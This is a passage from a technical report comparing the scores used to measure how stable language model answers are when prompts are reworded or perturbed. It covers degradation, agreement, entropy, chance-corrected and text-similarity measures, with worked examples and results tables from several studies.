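No single style of wording produces the best or worst score. The worst wording varies from request to request and from model to model. Within the Llama family, the models shared a worst wording in only about 2% of cases. The 9.4% is a lower bound for a very unlucky user, and it depends on the number of wordings for the same reason the spread does. A method with an independent 95% chance of success on each wording would succeed on all eleven only 57% of the time.

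Cao and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation for each request and concluded that larger models were no more robust, but that conclusion depends on measuring variation in points rather than as a proportion of the average score. The standard deviation averaged 11.8 points for the smaller of two Gemma models and 19.1 for the larger. But the smaller model's average score was only 15.3%, against 31.0% for the larger, so it had less room to fall. As a proportion of the average score, the standard deviation was 77% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger, which reverses the ranking. Among the Llama-2 models, this proportion likewise falls from 68% for the smallest to 53% for the largest.

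Zhuo and colleagues compare versions in pairs. For each question, they take every pair of prompts and calculate the absolute difference between the two marks. The PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average over pairs and then over questions:

question score = sum of |mark with prompt p − mark with prompt q| over all pairs / number of pairs

PSS = average of the question scores

The four versions of each question make six pairs. T's marks on question 4 are 1, 1, 1, 0, so three of the six pairs differ and the question scores 0.5. Its marks on question 5 are 1, 1, 0, 0, so four pairs differ and the question scores 0.67. The other three questions score 0, which gives T a PSS of 1.17 / 5, or 0.23. S has a PSS of 0.

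When answers are marked right or wrong, the PSS is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different marks on a randomly chosen question. When a judge model grades replies from 0 to 1 instead, the PSS is the expected difference in grade.

As a rule of thumb, Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1. Very good and very bad models can meet this standard automatically, because they have too few errors or too few successes for their marks to change often. If average accuracy is a and there are n prompts, the PSS can't exceed 2n × a(1 − a) / (n − 1). With the study's 12 prompts, any model with an average accuracy above about 95% or below about 5% is certain to fall under 0.1. In the experiments, sensitivity fell roughly in line with rising accuracy on the easier datasets.

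T's answers to question 5 also show that no score in this family records a change from one wrong answer to another. T answers C at level 2 and B at level 3. Both are wrong, so the mark stays at 0.

### Weighted accuracy and the Collapse Point

The scores described so far, apart from the PDR, ignore the order of the severity levels. T would have the same spread and PSS if it failed on the lightest perturbations and recovered on the heaviest. Golsefid, in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses two scores that depend on severity. One weights each answer by the magnitude of the change to the text, the character-based measure of difference that is 0 for identical texts:

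Stability = sum of (mark × magnitude) / sum of magnitudes

Suppose the magnitudes in the example are 0.1 at level 1, 0.2 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3. T's Stability is (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.6, or about 0.73. This is lower than its plain accuracy of 0.8 over the same levels because T makes more errors on the heavier perturbations. S has a Stability of 0.4, the same as its accuracy.

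The name "Stability" is misleading because the score is a weighted accuracy, so in this report's terms it measures robustness. A method that gives the same wrong answer to every input has a Stability of 0. The weights also have the faults of the magnitude measure, such as the high value it gives to a change in capitalization alone.

The Collapse Point is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the clean accuracy:

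Collapse Point = smallest level k with accuracy at k < 0.8 × clean accuracy

T collapses at level 3. At level 2 its accuracy is exactly 0.8, which is not below the threshold, so one more error there would have moved the Collapse Point to level 2. S never collapses, because its threshold is only 0.32. A cut-off reduces a gradual decline to a single level, and when there are few questions, one answer can change which level that is.

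Golsefid applied both scores to four models: OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Microsoft's small open model phi4-mini. Each model answered every accepted test once and every clean problem three times. The first row gives clean accuracy. The other rows give Stability, with any level of collapse in brackets.

| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
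|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Noisy input | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Context load | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
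| Knowledge Boundary | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

Rewording, noise, layout changes and extra text barely affected the two strongest models. Conflicting instructions eventually made all four models collapse. The two weaker models also collapsed under other families of changes, which differed between the two.

The Collapse Point is relative to each model's clean accuracy, and Golsefid believes this allows fair comparisons. It also sets a lower standard for weaker models. An accuracy of 0.70 counts as a collapse for o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini, but phi4-mini would have to fall below 0.58. This may partly explain why phi4-mini collapses later than the others in the Knowledge Boundary family.

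That family needs separate treatment because its questions have no answer, and accuracy on unaltered arithmetic questions is an odd baseline for refusals. One of the models under test, gpt-4o-mini, also graded the replies. The four models recognised missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. On impossible premises, the three commercial models objected only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 47% for phi4-mini.

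Because the impossible premises count as level 5, they also account for much of the sharp fall at the end of Golsefid's pooled curve, and conflicting instructions contribute to it. Between clean input and level 5, pooled accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.46 for gemini-2.5-flash, from 0.89 to 0.41 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.72 to 0.41 for phi4-mini. These figures therefore don't measure the effect of heavy typos or paraphrasing.

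The study also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how it answers. All four received the same prompt, but o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash returned only a final answer, while gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini wrote out their steps. The stronger results of the first two don't show that short answers are more robust, because the models differ in many other ways.

### The brittleness share

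Romanou and colleagues start from the variance of all the marks in the grid. For marks of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of right answers. It splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The variance between questions is high when a method always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within questions is high when the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The brittleness share is then

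brittleness share = average variance within questions / total variance

T gets question 4 right on three versions out of four, so the variance within that question is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. It gets question 5 right on two out of four, so the variance there is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The other three questions have no variance, and the average over all five is 0.0875. T is right in 17 of 20 cells, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The brittleness share is 0.0875 / 0.1275, about 0.69. S has no variance within questions, so its brittleness share is 0.

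The numerator is a rescaled PSS. With n versions of each question and marks of 0 and 1, the PSS equals the average variance within questions multiplied by 2n / (n − 1). In the example, 0.0875 × 8/3 gives 0.23 again. Romanou and colleagues also divide by total variance, which makes the result depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

If five questions that T always gets wrong were added, its brittleness share would drop from 0.69 to 0.18, even though its answers to the original five would stay the same. Adding five questions that it always gets right would lower the share only to 0.63. A high share can therefore mean that the benchmark has few questions that the method consistently fails, even if its answers rarely change. Guessing also produces a high share. A method that answered each of 16 versions of a question at random would have an expected share of about 0.94, because its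 chance of success would not depend on the question.

The table collects the results for S and T. "Better" means the value that the score treats as more robust.

| Score | S | T | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PDR, levels 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.20 | S |
| Spread | 0 | 0.40 | S |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.17 | S |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | T |
| PSS | 0 | 0.23 | S |
| Golsefid's Stability | 0.40 | 0.73 | T |
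| Collapse Point | None | Level 3 | S |
| Brittleness share | 0 | 0.69 | S |

T is more accurate than S at every level. S still does better on every score that measures change in correctness, because its errors are stable, while T does better on the two that measure how much correctness remains. So a score that requires the true answers can still rank the less accurate method first.

### What Brittlebench found

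Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench by applying 15 perturbations to existing benchmarks, which gives 16 versions of each question, including the clean text. They tested two commercial models and six open ones. The main results cover six multiple-choice sets: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA.

The table shows the main results from the October 2026 version of the paper, for prompts without solved examples. Each loss is the clean accuracy minus the lowest accuracy under any perturbation in the group, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. A loss of 0.0 means no perturbation in the group noticeably lowered accuracy.

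| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
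| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar number of points. Padding mostly affected the open models, and adding a persona, such as an expert role, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 15 points. The groups are not quite comparable, because the table takes the worst result in each group, which is harsher for the six word-level perturbations than for the other groups of three. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average loss over the six word-level changes was 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table.

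The largest loss in the table was 21.6 points, when putting quotation marks around the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. The model lost half its accuracy and was left at about the level of guessing. With solved examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks reduced accuracy to 10.7%. Random guessing should score higher than that, so many of the model's replies probably contained no usable answer.

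The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a largest loss of about 12%. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers collected answers. In March, they took the open models' answers from the probabilities of the options. The October appendix describes letting models reason freely, then requiring them to write the answer inside a tag. Between the versions, Qwen3 32B's clean accuracy rose from 54.8% to 81.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's average loss from padding rose from 2.4 points to 9.5. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile on the same benchmarks, depending on how researchers obtain its answers.

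Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing six benchmarks at random from their six, allowing duplicates, and recalculating the losses. GPT-5's word-level loss of 9.3 points has a 95% interval from 4.1 to 17.2, so its size depends strongly on the choice of benchmarks. The effects were sometimes much larger outside multiple choice. On GSM8K's maths problems, padding reduced Qwen 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

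Brittlebench calculates a model's brittleness share by adding up the variance within questions over all benchmarks and dividing by the sum of the total variances. In the March version, this share was roughly half for most open models and somewhat more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The paper notes that harsher perturbations would automatically raise the shares, so they can be used to compare models within Brittlebench but aren't fixed properties of the models.

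The same calculation for benchmarks gave shares above one half for MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that most models already know the material and differ mainly in how sensitive they are to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, so its high share could also come from weaker models guessing. Average accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, because saturation requires high scores and guessing produces scores near chance.

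In the March version, a single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the order most. Without solved examples, the average correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, where 1 means the same order. Adding spaces around punctuation left a correlation of 0.91. Some of the changes in rank must be swaps between models with scores so close that a fraction of a point can reverse their order.

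## How is stability scored when outputs are short answers or labels?

An agreement score compares a method's answers with one another, without using the true answers. When the outputs are option letters, category names or numbers, two answers either match or differ, so the score is based on counting matches. There are several ways to count them, and they can give quite different scores for the same answers.

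In the earlier example, methods S and T each answered one clean and three perturbed versions of five questions. S gave the same answer to all four versions of every question. T did so on questions 1 to 3, but gave D, D, D, B on question 4 and A, A, C, B on question 5.

| Score | What it measures | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of answers that differ from the clean one | 0 | 0.20 |
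| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of versions with the same answer | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unanimity | Share of questions with one answer on every version | 1 | 0.60 |
| Normalised entropy | How widely the answers to a question are spread | 0 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pairwise agreement, corrected for chance | 1 | 0.66 |

S gets the best possible value on every score, even though it answers three of the five questions wrongly.

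### Flip rate

The flip rate compares each perturbed version with the clean one:

flip rate = number of questions whose answer changes / number of questions

T has a flip rate of 0 at level 1, 0.2 at level 2 and 0.4 at level 3, for an average of 0.2. The average doesn't show that the rate rises with perturbation strength, so *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each strength. These rates are a counterpart to the degradation curve, but calculating them doesn't require true answers.

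A changed answer can affect correctness in different ways. Let b be the share of questions where a right answer becomes wrong, r the share where a wrong answer becomes right, and w the share where one wrong answer replaces another. Then

flip rate = b + r + w

accuracy lost = b − r

Answers that become correct and answers that become wrong cancel out in the accuracy, but both count toward the flip rate. In *perturber* (2026), a perturbation called "confusable words" barely changed any model's accuracy on a set of science questions, yet it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

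The two numbers together still don't determine b, r and w. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) inserted false health claims, labelled as unsupported, into prompts for four small models. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-7B both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but GPT-4.1-nano lost 8 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 6. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-nano changed more right answers, while Qwen more often switched between wrong ones. Qwen could instead have corrected more of its errors. It corrected at least some, because its accuracy on medical exam questions rose by two points when the false claims were present. The difference between the two models' accuracy losses is also small, at six questions out of 300.

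"Flip rate" has other meanings too. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong. This count is b alone, and it requires knowing the correct answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reorders the options of multiple-choice questions and counts the questions whose answer changes under at least one ordering. This flip rate is 1 minus unanimity, and would be 0.4 for T.

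The flip rate also depends on which version counts as the original. For T it is 0.2 with level 0 or level 1 as the original, 0.27 with level 2 and 0.4 with level 3. With typos, the clean text is the obvious original, but a set of twenty wordings of an instruction may not have one. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each version as the original in turn and average the results. For T the average is 0.27, which equals 1 minus its pairwise agreement. This always holds because the average counts every pair of versions equally.

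### Pairwise agreement

With n versions of a question, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers:

agreement on a question = number of matching pairs / [n(n − 1)/2]

pairwise agreement = average over all questions

For T, three of the six pairs match on question 4 and one of six matches on question 5. The other questions score 1, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.17) / 5, or about 0.73. This is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a randomly chosen question get the same answer. Adding more versions of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average, so pairwise agreement is the easiest of these scores to compare between studies.

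For T, the share of pairs with different answers is 0.27 and the PromptSensiScore is 0.23. They differ because PromptSensiScore counts T's two different wrong answers to question 5 as equal.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) calculates agreement separately for each pair of prompts. The mean is the same, but the separate values show which prompt's answers differ most from the rest. For example, T's answers at level 3 match those at each other level on only 60% of questions, while its answers at levels 0 and 1 match on every question.

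Liu wrote twenty wordings of an instruction to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person or a place. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement between two wordings was about 0.71, and accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81. In a second task, two models rated the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale. Here Liu gave partial credit for near matches:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two labels / largest possible distance)

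Agreement was nearly the same for every pair of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.02. But this formula is lenient, giving neighbouring labels a score of 0.8 and randomly chosen labels an average of about 0.61. When Liu required exact matches, agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06 for the two models. The low standard deviation means that most pairs of prompts disagree about equally often. Liu takes it to mean that the answers hardly depend on the wording, but any two prompts gave different labels to at least 29% of the statements.

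Researchers must also decide how to score a reply with no usable answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) asks each question in seven versions and counts a missing answer as disagreeing with every other reply, including another missing answer. Two A's, three B's and two missing answers therefore give 4 matching pairs out of 21, or 0.19. Dropping the missing answers would raise the score to 4 out of 10, or 0.40. This choice could affect a comparison between direct prompting and chain-of-thought if one method fails to produce a readable answer more often.

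### Unanimity

Unanimity is the strictest count:

unanimity = number of questions with the same answer on every version / number of questions

T is unanimous on three of five questions. Like worst-case accuracy, unanimity can fall but never rise as researchers add versions. If a method has an independent 95% chance of giving its usual answer on each version, it will give that answer on all 5 versions 77% of the time, but on all 24 versions only 29% of the time. Unanimity from 5 versions therefore can't be compared with unanimity from 24.

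Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 24 versions, which differed in wording, solved examples, temperature and added random strings. They compared unanimity, the share of inputs on which all versions gave the same answer, with a baseline that assumes independent errors. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, the baseline was 33% to 54%, but unanimity was 81% to 94% because the errors were concentrated on the same reviews. For the same reason, no simple formula can convert a score from 24 versions into one from 5, so researchers would have to recalculate it on random subsets of five.

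Including the number of runs in a score's name is good practice, as in the "total agreement rate at N runs". Atil and colleagues introduced this score in 2025 for repeated runs of the same prompt, and Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) describe it in *PromptResponse*. It has one form for the raw text and another for the answer extracted from that text.

Unanimity also limits how much accuracy can vary. If a question always gets the same answer, that answer is right on every version or wrong on every version. Only the remaining questions can make one version's accuracy differ from another's, so

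difference in accuracy between any two versions ≤ 1 − unanimity

Ok and colleagues prove this for reordered options, and the same reasoning applies to any set of versions with the same right answer. Researchers can therefore calculate an upper limit on the spread in accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. T reaches the limit exactly, since its accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and its unanimity is 0.6.

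Accuracy limits how often answers can change across versions of a question. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so with n versions and average accuracy a, the share of questions with differing answers is at most n(1 − a). A method that is 99% accurate over four versions must be unanimous on at least 96% of questions.

These scores don't show which options a model switches to when its answers change. One model may tend to switch to option A when the options are reordered, while another spreads its answers evenly across the letters. To tell them apart, Ok and colleagues calculate positional skew, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers on questions where the model's answer changes. If every option appears equally often in every position, multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. A model that changes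 its answers often with a slight preference for one letter can therefore have the same overall bias as one that changes them rarely with a strong preference.

### Entropy of the answers

Entropy measures how widely the answers to one question are spread. If p(a) is the share of versions that received answer a, then

entropy = −sum of p(a) × log₂ p(a)

normalised entropy = entropy / log₂ n

where n is the number of versions. The result is 0 when all answers match and 1 when every version gets a different answer. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) calls this score "output fluctuation". T scores 0.41 on question 4, 0.75 on question 5 and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.23.

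Unlike unanimity, entropy distinguishes one differing answer from an even split. If nine of ten versions get the same answer, the normalised entropy is 0.14. If five get one answer and five get another, it is 0.30. Pairwise agreement also distinguishes these cases, with scores of 0.80 and 0.44.

Some researchers divide by the logarithm of the number of possible labels rather than of the number of versions. Both give the same score for T, which has four versions and four possible labels. With 30 versions and six labels, answers spread evenly over all the labels score 1 using the number of labels and 0.53 using the number of versions. The number of versions is the more practical choice for maths problems, which have no fixed list of possible answers.

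### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, combine entropy with a second score that does use true labels. Their scores are for classification, where a model assigns each input to one of C classes. For an input x, they first average the model's predictions over Q wordings of the prompt:

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, prompt 1) + … + p(y | x, prompt Q)] / Q

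If each prompt produces a single label, p(y | x) is the share of prompts that gave label y. The sensitivity of x is the entropy of these shares divided by log C, with both logarithms to the same base. The overall sensitivity is the average over inputs, and computing it requires no true labels.

Consistency compares two inputs, x and x′, that belong to the same true class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ × sum over y of |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

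It is 1 if the two inputs receive every label equally often and 0 if they have no label in common. The score for a class is the average over its pairs of inputs. True labels are necessary for grouping the inputs, but the formula doesn't check whether the predictions are right. (Other papers often use "consistency" for plain stability.)

In the example, A is the right answer to both question 1 and question 5. If the letters are treated as classes, T's consistency on this pair is 0.5, because it always answers A to question 1 but only half the time to question 5. S always answers A to question 1 and B to question 5, so its consistency is 0, even though its sensitivity is 0, the best possible score.

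Errica and colleagues use sensitivity and consistency together to diagnose problems. High sensitivity with high consistency suggests that rewording causes the same mistakes throughout a class, which a better prompt might fix. If consistency is low, the mistakes differ from one input to the next, and the model itself may be the problem.

The study tested four models that are now outdated: Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The five datasets had between 2 and 14 classes. For each dataset, the study used a simple prompt, a prompt with detailed class descriptions and a prompt with one solved example per class. It used 30 wordings of the task description, including the original, and a temperature of zero.

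Among cases with a sensitivity of at least 0.05, the correlation between sensitivity and consistency was −0.03, so knowing one score barely helps predict the other. If the correlation was calculated over the combinations of model, dataset and prompt type, it used fewer than 60 points, too few to rule out a modest relationship.

They excluded those cases because consistency has a different meaning when sensitivity is near zero. Each input then gets the same label from almost every prompt, and consistency becomes the probability that two inputs of the same class share a label. If 80% of a class always gets the right label and the other 20% always gets the same wrong label, consistency is about 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Consistency therefore tends to rise and fall with accuracy. With the simple prompt, Llama 3 had a sensitivity below 0.05 on both an encyclopedia dataset and a set of scientific abstracts.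 It was 95% accurate on the first, with a consistency of 0.93, and 63% accurate on the second, with a consistency of 0.48.

Sensitivity and consistency aren't always linked to accuracy. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1. One that guesses at random scores near 1 on both, because every input receives roughly the same mixture of labels.

Sensitivity helps find faults in a prompt before anyone has labelled the data. When Errica and colleagues ranked inputs by Llama 3's sensitivity on the question-sorting task that Liu used, the ten most sensitive all asked for a date, such as "When was the telephone invented?" None of the six categories was obviously meant for dates. Revising prompts based on the most sensitive inputs reduced sensitivity and improved accuracy.

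### Agreement beyond chance

Two prompts that assign labels at random will agree half the time if there are two equally common labels and a quarter of the time if there are four. An agreement of 0.75 is therefore more impressive with four labels than with two. Social scientists faced the same problem when they measured whether human coders agreed on how to label texts. One of their solutions, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

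alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of pairs that disagree, or 1 minus pairwise agreement. D_e is the share that would disagree if all the answers were shuffled among the questions. If label k appears n_k times among N answers in total,

D_e = 1 − sum of n_k(n_k − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

T's 20 answers contain 6 A's, 6 B's, 5 C's and 3 D's, so D_e is 0.774. D_o is 0.267, which gives an alpha of about 0.66. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance agreement gives about 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

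*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) applies alpha to prompts and calls the result the Prompt Stability Score (PSS). The coders are repeated runs of the same prompt in one form of the score and different wordings of the prompt in the other. A large gap between the two scores shows that wording matters beyond the ordinary variation between runs. As a rough guide, the paper borrows 0.8, the value researchers often use for good agreement between people.

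PromptSensiScore has the same initials as the Prompt Stability Score, but a high value is bad rather than good. Unlike the Prompt Stability Score, it also requires true answers. The formula for D_o in the appendix by Barrie and colleagues omits a division by the number of versions minus one, so following it literally would give an alpha of −0.03 for T.

The main tests used GPT-3.5 on twelve labelling tasks, with 30 runs of each original prompt. Another model wrote the paraphrases at 25 temperatures, with higher temperatures producing looser rewordings. A falling score at high temperatures is weak evidence of fragility, because the paraphrases may no longer mean the same thing. But on several tasks, including judging a tweet's stance on Donald Trump, the score fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely at fairly low temperatures.

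Some of the instability came from badly formatted replies. When the researchers removed these from a task that sorted survey responses by political issue, stability improved sharply. Removing them barely improved stability on a task that predicted a person's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology, probably because that task was difficult for lack of information.

Correcting for chance makes alpha depend on how common each label is. Suppose two prompts label 100 texts as populist or not and agree on 96. If both labels are equally common, alpha is 0.92. If the prompts agree on only two populist texts and 94 others, alpha is 0.48. The lower value rightly reflects poor agreement on the rare label, but two prompting methods may use the labels in different proportions, so researchers comparing them should report plain agreement as well. If a method gives the same label to every text,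 D_o and D_e are both 0 and alpha is undefined.

### Questions with no right answer

Researchers give language models political and social surveys to find out which values their answers express. These questions have no correct answer, so the responses can't be scored for correctness. Scores that measure agreement between answers can still detect when a model agrees with a statement in one wording and disagrees with it in another that means the same thing. In that case, neither answer is good evidence of a settled view.

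Kamal and colleagues compared such belief questions, taken from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey, with objective ones from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. They scored stability as the share of a question's versions that received the most common answer. This gives higher values than pairwise agreement (0.85 instead of 0.73 for T), so the two scores can't be compared directly.

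| Perturbation | Objective | Belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Misspellings | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

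The models were less stable on belief questions under every kind of perturbation. The difference was largest when the layout or the order of the options changed, and almost disappeared when synonyms replaced words.

The option-order result calls for caution because reordering the options changes an answer's letter even when the answer itself stays the same. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct option when there was one, but don't describe matching options by content for belief questions, which have no correct option. Without the option-order row, the averages are about 0.91 for objective questions and 0.86 for belief questions, which reduces the difference from 6.2 points to 4.6.

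The answer scales may explain some of the remaining instability. A change from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as one from "agree" to "disagree", although only the second reverses the opinion. Giving partial credit for neighbouring answers, as Liu's formula does, would show how many of the changes were reversals.

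## How is stability scored for free text and for the model's probabilities?

Two summaries of the same article can agree on every fact but share almost no sentences. Exact matching counts them, and nearly every other pair of long outputs, as different, so any prompting method that produces long text would look almost completely unstable. Researchers who study free text therefore measure how similar two outputs are, or compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the text.

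### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L, a common score for summaries, looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The edit rate is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided here by the length of the longer text. Identical texts have a ROUGE-L of 1 and an edit rate of 0. The table compares four invented replies with "The drug is safe for children."

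| Other reply | Same verdict? | ROUGE-L | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is also safe for children. | Yes | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| The drug is not safe for children. | No | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Children can take this medicine without risk. | Yes | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Take one tablet daily with food. | No | 0 | 1.00 |

Both measures work well for the first and last replies. But they give the same score to the reply that adds "also" and the reply that adds "not", because each adds one word. They also rate the faithful paraphrase as almost as different as the unrelated advice about tablets.

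A cut-off doesn't solve this. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work that accepted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with a reference answer exceeded 0.3, and notes that this rule can miss equivalents such as acronyms. In the table, the rule would accept the reversal and reject the paraphrase. The edit rate is still useful when the wording matters, such as when a model has to reproduce a contract clause.

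### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives credit for synonyms. It represents each token by an embedding that depends on the words around it, then compares every token in one text with every token in the other, so "drug" can match "medicine". On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing measures.

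BERTScore is much weaker on small changes that alter a fact. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. BLEURT, a related measure trained on human quality ratings, has a similar problem with negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) show a sentence that paraphrases and negates its reference but still scores 0.67. After they retrained a small version of BLEURT on negated sentences, its sensitivity to negation on a set of translation errors was 0.93, but its sensitivity to replaced numbers was only 0.09.

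A simpler approach embeds each whole text as one vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited such a check in an AI agent system, where it was meant to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because all of them scored above 0.83. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

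Frias traces the problem to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while a full, faithful restatement replaces most of the words. In the test material, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Some embeddings therefore reflect a reversed meaning, but differences in wording can obscure this.

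The audit had only ten pairs of texts per condition and one annotator, and it tested instructions rather than answers. If answers behave the same way, a prompting method whose answers switch from "safe" to "not safe" could look more stable than one whose answers give the same verdict in different words.

### Entailment checks and judge models

An entailment check, like the one Golsefid applied to perturbed questions, can also compare two answers. It treats them as having the same meaning if each entails the other. This should separate "safe" from "not safe" and accept the paraphrase about medicine. The check can fail when one answer contains extra detail. "The drug is safe for children and costs £4" entails "The drug is safe for children", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the check counts the answers as different even if the user asked only about safety.

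*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) compared several measures with the judgments of three volunteers, who labelled pairs of answers to paraphrased questions as consistent or not. On answers from text-davinci-003, a long-outdated OpenAI model, the correlation with human labels was 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for a model that detects paraphrases and 0.26 for ROUGE-L.

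That advantage may not carry over to new material. Frias measured how often an entailment model ranked a faithful rewrite above one that changed the meaning. The model did so 83% of the time on the first set of texts but only 53% of the time on a second set, written in a separate session. Guessing would give 50%, and the second result has a wide 95% interval, from 36% to 71%.

Judge models are more flexible because researchers can tell them which differences to ignore. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a judge to decide whether two answers convey the same core information. That judge could ignore the price of the drug, but it might also ignore a changed dose in a long treatment plan if it treats the rest of the plan as the core.

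A judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recommends repeating judges' evaluations and also checking them against independent human ratings. The same caution applies when judges mark answers as correct.

### Combining measures into one risk score

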